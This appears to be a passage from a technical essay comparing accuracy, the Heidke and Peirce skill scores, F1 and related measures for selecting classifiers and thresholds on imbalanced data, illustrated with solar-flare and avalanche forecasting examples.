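Ebert and Milne add a practical reason for building the allowance for chance into the score. Without it, the score for random labels varies from one dataset to another. Random labels get an F1 of 0.5 if half the cases and half the labels are positive, but only 0.024 with Finley's totals. Someone used to balanced data could therefore think Finley's F1 of 0.37 was worse than guessing. A shifting baseline matters less in model selection, where only the order of the candidates counts. But it does help selection that, on both the Heidke and Peirce scores, a candidate that beats chance always ranks above one that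 gives every case the same label. Neither accuracy nor F1 guarantees this.

Collot and colleagues have a second complaint, which is harder to dismiss. When one class is rare, they say, the correction can push kappa towards zero even for a classifier that does well on that class. A model with H = 0.8 and F = 0.05 shows the effect:

| Base rate | Heidke score | Peirce score | False alarms per hit |
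|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 2% | 0.36 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.75 | 62 |

EUMeTrain's advice that Heidke scores "can safely be compared on different datasets" is therefore wrong unless the base rates are similar. It is less clear whether the fall in the score is a fault. In 100,000 cases with a base rate of 0.1%, the model catches 80 of the 100 positives but raises 4,995 false alarms. Its 5,015 errors are only 3% fewer than the 5,165 expected from random labels. The model does well if judged by the share of positives it catches, but people who had to investigate every alarm would find 62 false ones for each real event. The Peirce score would be the same if they found one false alarm for every 16 real events.

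## Why two scores order the same models differently

Suppose three models label the same 10,000 cases, 200 of which are positive. The models are invented, but the 2% base rate is about the same as in the full solar-flare data.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 200 positives | 40 | 110 | 180 |
| False alarms, out of 9,800 negatives | 20 | 130 | 1,470 |
| Hit rate (H) | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
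| False-alarm rate (F) | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.150 |
| Accuracy | 0.982 | 0.978 | 0.851 |
| Heidke Skill Score | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Peirce Skill Score | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.75 |

A has the highest accuracy, B the highest Heidke score and C the highest Peirce score, so a grid search over these three would return a different model for each scoring function.

Going from A to B adds 70 hits and 110 false alarms. Going from B to C adds another 70 hits and 1,340 false alarms. An extra hit raises accuracy by as much as an extra false alarm lowers it, so both moves lower accuracy. The 70 hits add 0.35 to the Peirce score, while 110 false alarms subtract 0.01 and 1,340 subtract 0.14, so both moves raise it. The first move raises the Heidke score, but the second does not. The reason is harder to see because the amount a hit adds to the Heidke score is not fixed.

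Reversals like this also occur with real models. In the flare forecasts of Ji and colleagues, a decision tree has a higher Peirce score than logistic regression (0.69 versus 0.65) but a lower Heidke score (0.15 versus 0.17).

### A fixed reference can't change the winner

When every model is compared with the same reference, a skill score built from accuracy only rescales accuracy. The more accurate model therefore always has the higher skill score, whether the reference is persistence, climatology or another model's forecasts.

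Flare forecasters have used a score of this kind under Heidke's name. Bobra and Couvidat (2014), in *Solar Flare Prediction Using SDO/HMI Vector Magnetic Field Data*, trained a support vector machine on 303 examples of solar regions about to produce a major flare and 5,000 examples of regions that stayed quiet. They give two definitions of the "Heidke Skill Score" from the flare literature. HSS₂ is the score that Doolittle derived. HSS₁, which they credit to Barnes and Leka (2008), takes the number of correct forecasts, subtracts the number of negatives, and divides by the number of positives:

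HSS₁ = [(a+d) − (b+d)] / (a+c) = (a−b) / (a+c)

The reference here is a forecaster who never predicts a flare and is therefore right on all b+d negatives. Dividing top and bottom by n shows how HSS₁ depends on accuracy:

HSS₁ = (accuracy − (1−s)) / s

On any one test set, HSS₁ rises linearly with accuracy. At a base rate of 2%, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.5 to HSS₁. Models A, B and C score 0.10, −0.10 and −6.45, which is the same order as on accuracy. Replacing accuracy with HSS₁ in a grid search would therefore change the scores considerably but select the same model, provided that every fold had the same base rate.

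Bobra and Couvidat call accuracy "meaningless" for flares because of the accuracy paradox, yet they think HSS₁ makes sense for flare prediction because always forecasting "no flare" is hard to beat. They fairly object that HSS₁ results from different studies aren't comparable. A model with a false-alarm rate of 2% raises 20 false alarms over 1,000 quiet regions and 200 over 10,000, so HSS₁ falls steeply as a dataset gains quiet regions, even if the model and the flares stay the same. A more basic problem for choosing between models on one test set is that HSS₁ ranks them exactly as accuracy does, so any reason to distrust accuracy for this purpose also applies to HSS₁.

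The formula is therefore worth checking whenever a flare paper reports tuning on "the Heidke Skill Score". Ji and colleagues give the formula for HSS₂, so replacing accuracy with it could have changed which model they selected.

### How Heidke's reference moves

The Heidke score (HSS₂) measures each model against its own reference. Deriving the score in terms of rates shows how large this effect is.

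Start with the hits. They make up a share sH of all cases, and random labels with the same predicted-positive rate r would produce a share rs. The difference is s(H − r). Since r is itself sH + (1−s)F, this equals

s(H − sH − (1−s)F) = s(1−s)(H−F)

Correct rejections exceed chance by the same amount, so accuracy exceeds chance accuracy by 2s(1−s)(H−F), which is the numerator of the Heidke score.

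The denominator is the share of errors that random labels would make. They wrongly label a negative as positive in r(1−s) of cases and a positive as negative in s(1−r). The sum is r + s − 2rs, or s + (1−2s)r. Putting the two parts together gives

HSS = 2s(1−s)(H−F) / [s + (1−2s)r]

On one test set s is constant, so a model affects the Heidke score only through r and H − F, which is its Peirce score. The Heidke score equals the Peirce score multiplied by 2s(1−s) / [s + (1−2s)r], which shrinks as the model labels more cases positive.

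| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted-positive rate (r) | 0.6% | 2.4% | 16.5% |
| Accuracy expected by chance | 97.4% | 95.7% | 82.2% |
| Gain over chance, in points | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Largest possible gain, in points | 2.6 | 4.3 | 17.8 |
| Heidke score (gain / largest possible gain) | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Multiplier on the Peirce score | 1.52 | 0.91 | 0.22 |

Model C has the largest gain over chance. But it labels 1,650 cases positive, and assigning that many positive labels at random would misclassify 17.8% of cases. C's error rate is only a sixth lower than that. Model A's gain is small because random labeling with its number of positives would already make few errors.

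At this base rate, the multiplier ranges from 1.96 for a model that labels almost nothing positive to 0.04 for one that labels everything positive. It equals 1 when r equals s. Most of the disagreement between the Heidke and Peirce scores about C comes from this multiplier, which depends on how many cases a model labels positive, not on how many of those labels are correct.

The Peirce score divides the same gain over chance by a fixed amount, 2s(1−s), which is 3.9 points here. This is the error rate of random labels that mark as many cases positive as there really are. *Binary Categorical Skill Scores*, the Developmental Testbed Center's guide for weather forecasters, describes the Peirce score as relative to a random forecast "constrained to be unbiased", meaning that r equals s. This is true only of the denominator, because the numerator subtracts the accuracy expected by chance at each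 model's own r. If the numerator also used the unbiased forecast, it would subtract the same amount from every model's accuracy, and the Peirce score would rank models just as accuracy does.

When the classes are balanced, 1 − 2s is zero and r drops out. The Heidke score then equals the Peirce score, and accuracy is (1 + PSS)/2, so all three select the same model. They disagree only when the classes are imbalanced. If positives are the majority, 1 − 2s is negative and the multiplier grows with r, so the Heidke score favours models that label more cases positive.

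### Equal-score lines

The ROC plane shows these trade-offs. For a given base rate, all the points to which a score gives the same value lie on a line. *The Geometry of ROC Space* (Flach, 2003) calls these lines isometrics and uses them to compare machine-learning scores. A model scores higher than another if it lies above and to the left of the line through the other model.

Lines of equal accuracy are parallel, with a slope of (1−s)/s. At a base rate of 2% the slope is 49, so a step to the right must come with a step up 49 times as large to keep accuracy the same. Lines of equal Peirce score are also parallel, but their slope is 1 at every base rate.

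The Heidke score's lines are straight but not parallel. Setting the formula equal to a constant k and multiplying out the denominator leaves an equation with only plain multiples of H and F in it, which describes a straight line. One point satisfies the equation for every k: the point where H − F and s + (1−2s)r are both zero. If H equals F, then r equals them both, so the point is

H = F = −s / (1−2s)

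At a base rate of 2%, the lines of equal Heidke score all meet just outside the bottom-left corner of the plane, at a hit rate and false alarm rate of −0.021, which no model can have. From there they fan out across the plane. The line for a score of 0 runs along the diagonal, with a slope of 1. The line for a score of 1 passes through the top-left corner, with a slope of (1−s)/s, where s is the base rate. The Heidke score therefore weighs hits against false alarms as the Peirce score does for models barely better than chance, and as accuracy does for models close to perfect.

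When positives are the rarer class, we can therefore rank models by the slope of the line from the common point to each model. The slope is (H+v)/(F+v), where v = s/(1−2s), and the model with the steepest line has the highest Heidke score. The slopes are 9.7 for A, 16.7 for B and 5.4 for C, so B ranks first.

The slope is 31 from A to B and 2.6 from B to C, and comparing these with the slopes of each score's lines shows which model wins. Both steps are flatter than accuracy's line, which has a slope of 49, so each ends below that line and A wins. Both are steeper than the Peirce line, which has a slope of 1, so each ends above it and C wins. The Heidke line through A has a slope of 9.7, so B is above it. The Heidke line through B has a slope of 16.7, so C is below it, and B wins.

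B doesn't owe its win to being in the middle. If the three models kept the same H and F while the base rate changed, the winners would be:

| Score | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | below 3.1% | 3.1% to 28% | above 28% |
| Heidke | below 0.45% | 0.45% to 20% | above 20% |
| Peirce | never | never | always |

Classifier A ranks first on both accuracy and the Heidke score when fewer than 0.45% of cases are positive, and B ranks first on both when 3.1% to 20% are. Above 28%, C ranks first on all three scores. Replacing accuracy with the Heidke score would change the selection only between 0.45% and 3.1%, the range that includes the flare data, and between 20% and 28%. These ranges depend on the candidates, so the base rate alone isn't enough to tell whether the replacement would change the selection.

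The lines of equal F1 also fan out from a common point, which Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025) locate at F = −s/(1−s) and H = 0 in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* At a base rate s of 2%, that point is at F = −0.020, very close to the Heidke score's common point. The two fans nearly coincide except at tiny hit rates. The three models have F1 scores of 0.31, 0.50 and 0.19, which put them in the same order as their Heidke scores.

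F1 and the Heidke score can still disagree about extreme classifiers. F1 gives 0.02 to a model that finds two of the 200 positives and raises no false alarms, and 0.04 to a model that labels everything positive. The Heidke score reverses the order, giving the first model 0.02 and the second 0.

Precision's lines of equal score also form a fan, with their common point exactly in the bottom-left corner. Piérard and colleagues point out that as positives become rarer, F1's common point moves into that corner too, and F1 ends up ranking models by precision and ignoring recall. The Heidke score tends to do the same, because its common point also moves there. But this happens only when the base rate is small compared with the models' false-alarm rates, which are very low for good models of rare events. Precision is highest for A at every base rate, yet F1 and the Heidke score both remain highest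 for B until fewer than about one case in 220 is positive.

Flach uses the shape of the lines to describe a score's trade-off between hits and false alarms. If the lines are parallel, the trade-off is the same everywhere. If they fan out, it changes as the score changes. If they curve, as Flach finds for some of the rules that decide how a decision tree splits its data, it differs even between models with the same score.

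Meteorologists draw a similar distinction algebraically. *Equitability Revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) discusses a 1992 proposal that a good score should be a weighted sum of the four counts, with weights that depend on nothing in the table except the base rate. The Peirce score can be written this way, but the Heidke score can't. Turning one miss into a hit adds 0.005 to the Peirce score of any of the three models, but it adds 0.0065 to A's Heidke score and 0.0010 to C's. Hogan and colleagues see an advantage in a score that is equally sensitive for strong and weak forecasters, but think the 1992 requirement can safely be dropped.

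### When the scores must agree

If one model has a higher H and a lower F than another, it scores higher on accuracy, the Heidke score and the Peirce score. For accuracy and the Peirce score, this is obvious from the formulas. It is less obvious for the Heidke score, because a higher hit rate also raises r and so shrinks the multiplier. However, the score's derivative with respect to H has the same sign as s + (1−2s)F, and its derivative with respect to F has the opposite sign to s + (1−2s)H. Both expressions lie between s and 1−s, so they are positive. A higher hit rate therefore raises the Heidke score, and a higher false-alarm rate lowers it, at any base rate.

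So after a grid search, any candidate that another one beats on both rates can be discarded before choosing a score. If one candidate beats all the others on both rates, accuracy and the Heidke score would both select it. The two scores can disagree only about candidates like A, B and C, where the one with more hits also has more false alarms. (A, B and C could even be one model at three thresholds.) Piérard, Halin and colleagues (2024), in *Foundations of the Theory of Performance-Based Ranking*, expect anyone who works with the ROC plane to accept that a model is better if it is ahead on both rates. When each model is ahead on one rate, they think few people would say which is better, since that depends on what the application needs.

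They also notice that people who look at precision and recall instead reach different conclusions from the same data. Being better on both of those isn't the same as being better on H and F, and it doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. Take two more models on the 10,000 cases:

| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 40 | 120 |
| False alarms | 60 | 150 |
| Precision | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Recall (H) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
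| Accuracy | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Heidke score | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Peirce score | 0.19 | 0.58 |

E finds three times as many positives as D, and a larger share of its alarms are right, but it makes 230 errors to D's 220, so accuracy ranks D higher. Because most of the alarms from either model are false, E's extra 80 hits come with 90 extra false alarms. Among models that do better than chance at spotting a rare class, one with higher precision and recall always has a higher Heidke score, Peirce score and F1 too. Of accuracy's disagreements with these scores, this one is probably the hardest to defend to someone who cares about finding the positives.

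### Scores that always select alike

Some scores with different names and values can't disagree about two models on the same test set:

| Scores | How they are related |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, error rate, HSS₁ | HSS₁ = (accuracy − 1 + s)/s |
| Heidke score, Gilbert Skill Score | Gilbert = HSS/(2 − HSS) |
| Peirce score, balanced accuracy, ad − bc | balanced accuracy = (1 + PSS)/2; ad − bc = n²s(1−s) × PSS |
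| F1, Jaccard index | Jaccard = F1/(2 − F1) |

The Gilbert Skill Score, also called the equitable threat score, is Gilbert's second formula of 1884. Models A, B and C score 0.18, 0.32 and 0.09 on it. These scores are lower than their Heidke scores, but the models rank in the same order.

The Gilbert score depends on the Heidke score exactly as the Jaccard index depends on F1, and there is a reason for it. Let x be the number of hits beyond those expected by chance. Random labels would then make 2x more errors than the model's own b + c, and the Heidke score is the share of those expected errors that the model avoids:

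HSS = 2x / (2x + b + c), Gilbert = x / (x + b + c)

Replacing x with a, the total number of hits, turns these formulas into those for F1 and the Jaccard index. The Heidke score is therefore F1 with the hits expected by chance removed. Chance accounts for only 4.8 of model B's 110 hits, so its Heidke score of 0.49 is very close to its F1 of 0.50. Model C's 1,650 positive labels would produce 33 hits by chance, and its Heidke score is 0.16, compared with an F1 of 0.19.

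Solar flare papers often report several of these scores. Bobra and Couvidat, for example, give formulas for the Heidke, Gilbert and Peirce scores, as do Ji and colleagues. When one model beats another on both Heidke and Gilbert, the Gilbert result adds no evidence, because those two scores always rank models in the same order. Agreement between Heidke and Peirce is more informative because their rankings can differ.

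### Weights for the four outcomes

Piérard and a group of colleagues at the University of Liège have worked out a general theory of which scores are fit for ranking. In *Foundations*, Piérard and colleagues set three conditions for an ordering of models:

- Adding or removing a model must not change the order of the others.
- If one model's results are certain to be no better than another's, it must not rank above it.
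- Combining models at random must not be a sure way to get something that ranks above the best of them or below the worst.

They then define a family of "ranking scores", all of which meet these conditions. Each one assigns a weight to each of the four outcomes, and divides the weight of the correct labels by the weight of all labels:

(w₁a + w₄d) / (w₁a + w₂b + w₃c + w₄d)

Accuracy is the case where all the weights are equal. Piérard and colleagues list the weights for 14 scores, including these, with the values worked out here for a base rate of 2%:

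| Ranking of | Hit | False alarm | Miss | Correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Peirce score | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Heidke score | 0.9996 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0004 |

The weights for the Heidke score come from a proof in *The Tile* (Piérard, Halin and colleagues, 2024). Let q = s² + (1−s)². A hit gets a weight of (1−s)²/q, a correct rejection gets s²/q, and each kind of error gets 1/2. The resulting ranking score is q × HSS + 2s(1−s). When s is fixed, this score increases linearly with HSS, so both scores rank models identically.

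The Heidke row is almost the same as the F1 row. The Heidke score gives a hit 2,401 times the weight of a correct rejection, which is the square of the ratio of negatives to positives. Model B's 9,670 correct rejections together weigh about as much as four hits. When the classes are balanced, the weights are all one half and the score ranks models in the same order as accuracy.

The Tile is a square map on which every ranking score has a place. Accuracy is in the centre and F1 is halfway up the right-hand edge. Piérard and colleagues show that the Heidke score, also called kappa, moves along the straight line between them as the base rate changes. By the weights above, it is 69% of the way from accuracy to F1 at a base rate of 30%, 88% of the way at 20%, and over 99.9% at 2%. For rare events, switching from accuracy to the Heidke score is therefore close to switching to F1. The Peirce score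 instead moves along a diagonal, towards the corner where recall is.

Cohen's correction for chance turns accuracy and F1 into exactly the same score, kappa. The correction subtracts the score that random labels would get and divides by one minus that value. Piérard and colleagues prove that, at a fixed base rate, all scores on the same horizontal line of the map rank classifiers identically after this correction, and they regret the "enormous loss of diversity".

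Although the Heidke row gives false alarms and misses the same weight, an extra hit and an extra false alarm don't cancel out, because turning a miss into a hit removes an error and also adds a heavily weighted success. The Jaccard index gives each error a weight of 1 and F1 gives it one half, but they rank models identically because the order depends only on the ratio of the weights for hits and correct rejections and the ratio of the weights for misses and false alarms. *Foundations* also warns against guessing which outcomes a score rewards from the look of its formula.

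Kappa and balanced accuracy meet the three conditions only if all the models are tested on data with the same base rate, as in a grid search with a common test set. The Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between a model's labels and the true labels, fails the third condition even then.

For example, suppose a coin toss decides, for each case, whether to use model A's label or model C's. The expected result is 110 hits and 745 false alarms. In the ROC plane, this combined classifier lies at the midpoint of the line from A to C.

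| | A | C | Coin toss between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heidke score | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

When the equal-score lines are straight, the mixture must score between the two classifiers it combines. The Matthews coefficient has curved equal-score lines, and the mixture ranks below both classifiers. Piérard and colleagues conclude that nobody should rank classifiers by it. That seems too strong as practical advice, because few people include coin-toss mixtures in a grid search. On these three models, the Matthews coefficient also selects B, as the Heidke score does. But no set of weights for the four outcomes can reproduce the Matthews ranking, so it is harder to say what someone who selects by it prefers.

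## The decision threshold and the error costs each score implies

The best threshold for a model can depend on the score used. Suppose a model's readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for negatives and 2.3 for positives. With 200 positives among 10,000 cases, as before, each reading corresponds to a probability that the case is positive, such as about 25% for a reading of 2.36. Each row of the next table uses the threshold that maximises one score.

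| Score to maximise | Best threshold | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | Heidke | Peirce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 59 | 22 | 0.984 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Heidke | 0.25 | 94 | 87 | 0.981 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Peirce | 0.02 | 175 | 1,226 | 0.875 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

All three rows use the same probabilities. Replacing accuracy with the Heidke score here yields more positive labels, not a better-informed model.

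### Deriving the best threshold

The best threshold is the value of p, a case's true probability of being positive, above which changing the model's label from negative to positive raises the score on average.

Relabelling a case raises expected accuracy if p is above 1/2, because the new label is right with probability p and the old one with probability 1−p.

The Peirce score is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. In a sample of n cases with base rate s, relabelling a case from negative to positive adds p/(ns) to the hit rate and (1−p)/(n(1−s)) to the false-alarm rate on average, where p is the probability that the case is positive. The relabelling therefore raises the expected score if p is above s.

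The Heidke score is a fraction, with 2(a/n − rs) on top and s + (1−2s)r below. Relabelling adds 2(p−s)/n to the top and (1−2s)/n to the bottom. A fraction rises when the ratio of the two additions is larger than the fraction itself, so when positives are the rarer class, relabelling helps if

p > s + HSS × (1/2 − s)

At the best threshold, the HSS in this formula equals its highest attainable value, k, so the threshold is s + k(1/2 − s). As k rises from 0 to 1, this moves from the Peirce threshold, s, to the accuracy threshold, 1/2.

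The same steps for F1, which is 2a/n divided by r + s, give a threshold of half the best attainable F1. In the example, this threshold is also about 0.25 and gives 95 hits and 90 false alarms.

These results agree with a general threshold formula that Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues proved for every score that is a ratio of weighted sums of the four counts (*Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics*, 2014). They list thresholds of 1/2 for accuracy, the base rate for balanced accuracy, and half the best F1 for F1. They don't mention the Heidke score, but substituting its weights into their formula gives s + k(1/2 − s). Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy prove the F1 result separately in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014).

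Singh and Khim (2021), in *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy*, extend the principle to any score calculated from the four counts, provided that correcting an error never lowers the score. For each such score, some threshold on the true probability does at least as well as any other way of assigning labels, though cases exactly at the threshold may need random labels. For example, if all cases look alike and the score is hits multiplied by correct rejections, giving every case the same label scores zero, and a coin toss does better. The Heidke score never requires random labels, because its lines of equal score are straight.

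The Heidke threshold depends on k, and k depends on the threshold. *Binary Classification with Karmic, Threshold-Quasi-Concave Metrics* (Yan, Koyejo and colleagues, 2018) describes this general problem as a fixed-point equation. In the example, a few rounds of substitution solve it. A threshold of 0.02 gives a Heidke score of 0.19, and putting that score into the formula gives a new threshold of 0.11. The score at 0.11 is 0.42, which gives a threshold of 0.22. The next round gives 0.25, where the threshold settles.

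Models only estimate probabilities, so searching for the threshold is safer than calculating it. Koyejo and colleagues fit the model on one part of the training data and try thresholds on another. The formulas can still be used to check the probabilities. *Why do some probabilistic forecasts lack reliability?* (Kubo, 2019) proves that if probabilities are reliable, the Peirce score peaks when the threshold equals the base rate, and confirms this on published solar-flare models. A peak at another threshold is therefore a sign of unreliable probabilities, although a peak at the base rate doesn't prove that they are reliable.

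### From thresholds to prices

Choosing a probability threshold t implies a judgment about how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a case has probability t of being positive, a positive label has a 1−t chance of being a false alarm and a negative label has a t chance of being a miss. The two labels are equally good only if one miss does as much harm as (1−t)/t false alarms. This ratio is the relative harm of a miss.

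At a base rate of 2%, with a best Heidke score of 0.49, one missed positive counts as much as 1 false alarm under accuracy, about 3 under the Heidke score and 49 under the Peirce score. *Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints* (2022) supports this reading with a proof in its appendix that, for a ratio score, the labels that maximise a particular score with fixed weights also maximise the ratio. Maximising the Heidke score therefore amounts to minimising the expected weighted sum of errors, with weights that nobody has stated.

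That price also changes with how predictable the event is. At the same 2% base rate:

| Best attainable Heidke score | Threshold | False alarms per miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 6.1 |
| 0.49 | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.38 | 1.6 |

Suppose there is a 15% chance of a flare tomorrow. To maximize the Heidke score, a forecaster whose best score is 0.25 should issue a warning and one whose best score is 0.49 should not, even if they agree on the 15% and serve the same users. The second forecaster would withhold the warning because its forecasts on other days are better, which seems a poor reason.

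Lipton and colleagues find the same oddity in F1 and contrast it with ordinary cost-based decisions, where the threshold depends only on the costs. If an uninformative model gives every case the same probability, labelling every case positive maximises expected F1, however rare positives are. The expected Heidke score for such a model is zero, however the cases are labelled.

The Peirce score treats one missed event as equal to (1−s)/s false alarms, where s is the event's frequency, so the weight on a miss depends only on rarity. Ebert and Milne consider this an advantage for rare and severe events, though they concede that it would become a disadvantage for severe events that are common. But even among rare events, rarity doesn't measure harm. If floods in a town fall from 5% of days to 1%, the weight on a missed flood rises from 19 false alarms to 99, while the damage from a missed flood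 may be unchanged.

As events become rarer, the number of false alarms accepted for one more hit rises more slowly under the Heidke score than under the Peirce score, and the Heidke hit rate falls. In the bell-curve example, when the base rate drops from 2% to 0.1%, the hit rate at the best Heidke threshold falls from 47% to 19%, while the hit rate at the best Peirce threshold stays at 87%. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) reports that as positives become very rare, the best threshold for several other common scores, including the Matthews coefficient, can also give a low or even near-zero hit rate.

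### Known costs and unknown ones

Someone who knows that a miss is m times as bad as a false alarm can set the threshold at 1/(1+m) without using a skill score. The best candidate is then the one with the lowest total when the number of false alarms is added to m times the number of misses. The next table gives that total for the bell-curve model.

| Price of a miss (m) | Accuracy's threshold | Heidke threshold | Peirce threshold | Threshold of 1/(1+m) |
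|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 163 | 193 | 1,251 | 163 |
| 3 | 446 | 404 | 1,301 | 404 |
| 10 | 1,434 | 1,143 | 1,476 | 968 |
| 49 | 6,942 | 5,264 | 2,451 | 2,451 |

Each score does well when the ratio of error costs is close to the one it implies. At a ratio of 10, none of them does nearly as well as the threshold calculated from the costs.

Meteorologists have a similar calculation for deciding whether to take precautions. If protection costs C and an unprotected event causes a loss of L, protection is worthwhile when the event's probability exceeds C/L. Baldwin and Kain (2006), in *Sensitivity of Several Performance Measures to Displacement Error, Bias, and Event Frequency*, cite Richardson's 2000 result that the Peirce score equals the greatest relative economic value a forecast system can have for a user whose C/L equals the base rate. Users with a different C/L may need a different forecast.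 Baldwin and Kain also describe a 2001 study by Thornes and Stephenson of a city deciding when to treat slippery roads. One forecast provider predicted 1.8 times as many events as occurred, and another predicted the right number. Various accuracy measures favoured the second provider, but the first provider's forecasts were worth more to the city.

The usual reply is that costs are seldom known, which is most persuasive for benchmarks because they have no particular user. In *Balancing the Scales*, Abdelhamid and Desai (2024) tested methods on 30 datasets from different fields and chose F1 to treat them all alike. They acknowledged that real applications often have their own cost tables.

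The reply is weaker for a model that someone will use. Choosing a skill score still implies how many false alarms a miss is worth, and a rough estimate of that ratio may be enough to choose a threshold. In the example, the Heidke threshold has the lowest total error cost of the three when the ratio is between about 1.8 and 14, so a user who is sure only that it lies between 2 and 14 can rule out the other two.

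People can also reveal how heavily they weigh misses against false alarms without stating a number. *Metric Elicitation* (2022) describes a procedure by Hiranandani and colleagues in which an expert repeatedly chooses the better of two classifiers. Each fixed relative weight corresponds to one threshold, so a binary search over thresholds can find the expert's weight from these choices. This assumes that the expert's preferences are consistent and that each extra error of a given type is as bad as the last. The second assumption would fail at a hospital that can follow up only 50 alarms a day, since the fifty-first false alarm would be worse than the first.

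### How many neighbours make an avalanche warning

Avalanche forecasts based on similar past days have a threshold that is easy to see: the minimum number of those days that must have had an avalanche. Heierli, Purves and colleagues (2004), in *Verification of nearest-neighbours interpretations in avalanche forecasting*, used the ten most similar days, or nearest neighbours, and called those with an avalanche "positive neighbours". Their Swiss data covered 1,048 days, 78 of them with avalanches. The Scottish data covered 1,284 days, 253 with avalanches. Ebert and Milne analysed the resulting scores:

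| | Swiss data | Scottish data |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 7.4% | 19.7% |
| Minimum with the highest Peirce score | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Minimum with the highest Heidke score | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Peirce price of a miss, from the base rate | 12.4 | 4.1 |

In the Swiss data, never forecasting an avalanche gives the highest accuracy, because no more than 30% of avalanche forecasts were correct at any decision threshold.

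As the formulas predict, the Peirce threshold is below the Heidke one, but the exact numbers fit less well. If the share of positive neighbours were a true probability, the Peirce score in the Swiss data should be highest at a minimum of 1, since 10% is above the base rate of 7.4%. It was highest at 2, so avalanches occurred on fewer than 7.4% of the days with exactly one positive neighbour. Heierli and colleagues found the shares fairly reliable wherever they had enough days, so this may be a small bias or just chance. Only 15 of the 1,048 Swiss days had more than four positive neighbours, so they had very little data on the higher shares.

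In Switzerland, the thresholds selected by the two scores differ only on days with exactly two positive neighbours. If about 20% of those days have an avalanche, warnings on them produce four false alarms per hit. In Scotland, the thresholds differ on days with three or four positive neighbours, when warnings produce about 2.3 and 1.5 false alarms per hit, respectively. So anyone who thinks a missed avalanche is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the Peirce choice to the Heidke choice in both places, even if they don't accept the Peirce ratio of 12.4.

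The Peirce score gives a miss three times as much weight, relative to a false alarm, in Switzerland as in Scotland, and there is little reason to accept that difference. The Swiss forecasts help officials decide whether to close roads and railways or evacuate houses, and the Scottish ones inform mountaineers, but the weights don't depend on these uses. The Swiss weight is higher because avalanche days are rarer in the Swiss data, which include only large avalanches that might reach traffic routes or settlements. Counting smaller slides as well would have lowered the weight given to missing a large one.

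Ebert and Milne recommend the Peirce minimums because they consider the most skilful forecast the best, and would use accuracy only to break ties. Heierli and colleagues think the choice should depend on the case, including the consequences of misses and false alarms. That seems right for a decision about closing a road, since a forecast's skill is separate from its value.

### What remains after each model has its own threshold

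If every classifier uses a threshold of 0.5, switching to a different score may simply favour whichever one labels more cases positive. Giving each classifier its own best threshold for the chosen score removes this effect. A classifier whose ROC curve lies above another's everywhere will then score higher on accuracy, the Heidke score and the Peirce score, because it gets more hits at the same false alarm rate.

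Real disagreements about models remain when the curves cross. Suppose two models sort the same 10,000 cases into three bands:

| Band | Model X: cases (positives) | Model Y: cases (positives) |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 40 (38) | 200 (110) |
| Medium risk | 1,000 (60) | 1,000 (60) |
| Low risk | 8,960 (102) | 8,800 (30) |

X identifies a few positives with near certainty and has little information about the rest. Y is less certain about any single case but concentrates most of the positives in its top two bands. With the best threshold for each score, the results are:

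| Score | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.984 | 0.982 |
| Heidke | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Peirce | 0.39 | 0.74 |

Accuracy selects X, and the other two scores select Y. No change of threshold can turn X into Y, so here the choice of score determines which information the user gets. Error costs can also decide between X and Y, because Y is better once a miss is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm.

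The threshold is also not all that matters when a model is too simple to represent the true probabilities. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (2025) gives a two-dimensional example in which the best straight-line boundary for a score in the F1 family has a significantly different direction from the one that ordinary training finds. Changing the threshold can't correct this, because it shifts the boundary without rotating it.

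In *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015), a support vector machine trained with unequal error costs reached an F1 of 67.5% after threshold tuning, the best possible score on the paper's 100,000 artificial cases. Logistic regression, which couldn't follow the curved shape of the probabilities, reached only 56.5%.

### Class weights and resampling

Many people deal with imbalance during training, for example by weighting classes, instead of moving the threshold. If each positive counts w times in the training loss, a model that fits the weighted data well will learn odds that are w times too high. Its threshold of 0.5 is then equivalent to a true probability of 1/(1+w), which is the right threshold if a miss is w times as bad as a false alarm. Singh and Khim call weighting statistically equivalent to threshold selection.

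The common "balanced" option sets w, the weight on positives relative to negatives, to the ratio of negatives to positives. This moves the threshold to the base rate, so it weights the two kinds of error as the Peirce score does, even if nobody chose that score. When a grid search includes class weights, as it can in flare forecasting, changing the scoring function partly amounts to changing the threshold.

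Duplicating positives or discarding negatives at random has much the same effect. The thinned flare data have 6.4 negatives per positive instead of about 50, so a model fitted to them would overstate the odds of a flare by a factor of nearly 8. A threshold of 0.5 on its output would correspond to a probability of about 0.11 in the full data.

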